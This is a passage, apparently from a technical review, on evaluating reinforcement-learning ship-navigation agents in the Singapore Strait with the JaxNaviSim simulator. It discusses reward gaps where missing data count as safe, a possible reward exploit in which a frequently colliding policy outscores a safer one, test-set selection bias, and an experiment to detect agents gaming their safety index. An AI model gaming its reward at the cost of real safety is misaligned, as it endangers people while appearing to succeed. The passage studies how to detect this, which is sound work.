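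An attacker finds failures, but a designer also needs measures of ordinary performance that the agent did not train on. JaxNaviSim provides several. It turns recorded passages through eight areas of the Singapore Strait into tasks and tests whether a policy can steer each vessel to where the recorded ship went. Policies train on traffic from January to September 2024 and are tested on traffic from October to December.

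The simulator records whether the vessel reached its goal, whether its hull overlapped another, its closest clearance, its distance from the recorded track and how abruptly it moved. The reward determines which of these measures are held out. Pham and colleagues' reward penalises both collisions and small clearances, so for agents trained on it, only the track and motion measures are fully independent.

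The clearance penalty is zero when the program cannot check any pair of ships, for example because a neighbour's recorded position is missing. The collision test skips the same ships. Missing data therefore count as safety in both the reward and the test, much as poor tracking lowers the calculated collision probability for satellites. An agent cannot delete another ship's record, so it has no obvious way to exploit this gap. The simulator also checks for contact only every ten seconds, so it could miss a brief collision. Two ships closing at 14 m/s move 140 m relative to each other in that time.

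One published result shows why several measures are necessary. In the western traffic lanes, a policy trained on the reward alone reached its goal in 99.5% of cases and collided in 56%. A policy trained on the same reward, but penalised for departing from human-like steering, reached its goal in 43% and collided in 7%. The reward gives 200 points for reaching the goal and deducts 20 for each step in collision, and a collision does not end the episode. On those two terms alone, ignoring discounting, the policy that collided more often scores higher unless its collisions last more than about 11 steps on average.

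It may therefore be an observed exploit, but Pham and colleagues do not report each policy's total reward. In the other three areas with moving traffic, the human-like policy reached more goals and had far fewer collisions. Poor learning is a likelier explanation than an exploit for the collisions there.

A held-out measure can also lose its independence. Pham and colleagues chose which saved version of each policy to report partly by its results on the test traffic. When they chose using October's traffic and tested on the next two months, the share of goals reached was 0.19 points lower on average. The effect was small here, but a designer who repeatedly picks the version that scores best on a test is optimising for that test.

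### Training on each index and scoring on the others

A cross-index test would show how much of an agent's good score belongs to the index that trained it. The researcher would train separate groups of agents on

- the product of DCPA and TCPA scores
- the weighted index of Larsen and colleagues
- the larger of two risks, as in Waltz and Okhrin's design
- the degree of domain violation
- the manoeuvre count
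- the clearance penalty of Pham and colleagues.

A control group would receive rewards only for arriving and penalties only for colliding. Every group would use the same ship, sensors, learning algorithm, training encounters and collision penalty. The ship should respond realistically to its rudder and engine, because the manoeuvre count depends on how the ship can move.

The indices have no common scale, so giving them equal weights would not compare them fairly. An agent with a heavily weighted index might look safer only because it takes longer detours. The researcher could train each group at three weights and compare agents with similar travel times. With ten training runs for each of the 18 combinations of group and weight, and ten for the control group, the experiment would need 190 agents.

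The researcher would then score every agent on all six indices, and on collisions, closest clearance and rule compliance in encounters where a rule applies. Comparing each score with the control group's would help distinguish several outcomes.

| Index used in training | Rival indices | Collisions and clearance | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | The index led to safer steering |
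| Better | Worse | Better | The rival indices penalise some safe behaviour |
| Better | Worse | Worse | The agent may have exploited its index |
| Better | Better | Worse | The indices may share a blind spot |
| No better | Any | Any | The agent did not learn to lower its index |

Agreement between the indices would be weak evidence by itself, because most of them use constant-velocity forecasts. The tests should therefore include encounters in which target ships turn unexpectedly and encounters found by an attacker trained against each group.

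Judging by the formulas, an agent trained on the weighted index might overtake too closely, and one trained on its own asymmetric domain might sail close alongside a neighbour to port. If neither behaviour appeared in tests, the formulas' weaknesses would matter less in training than they do in theory.

A competent agent rarely collides, so the test needs many encounters. Distinguishing a collision rate of 1% from one of 2% requires about 2,300 encounters per agent at the usual statistical standards. JaxNaviSim can run a learned policy at about 22,400 steps per second on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, simulating 2,300 one-hour passages would take about 37 seconds, not counting the time to calculate the indices. Training the agents would take far longer than running these simulations.

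A bad pattern in the scores would still not prove an exploit. The researcher would have to change only the suspicious behaviour and see whether the training score fell, as Zhu and colleagues did when they smoothed a driving agent's plans. The researcher could also score versions of the agent saved throughout training. If an agent's own index kept improving after the collision rate had begun to rise, these scores would show when training should have stopped, without the researcher estimating the angle that the early-stopping rule requires.
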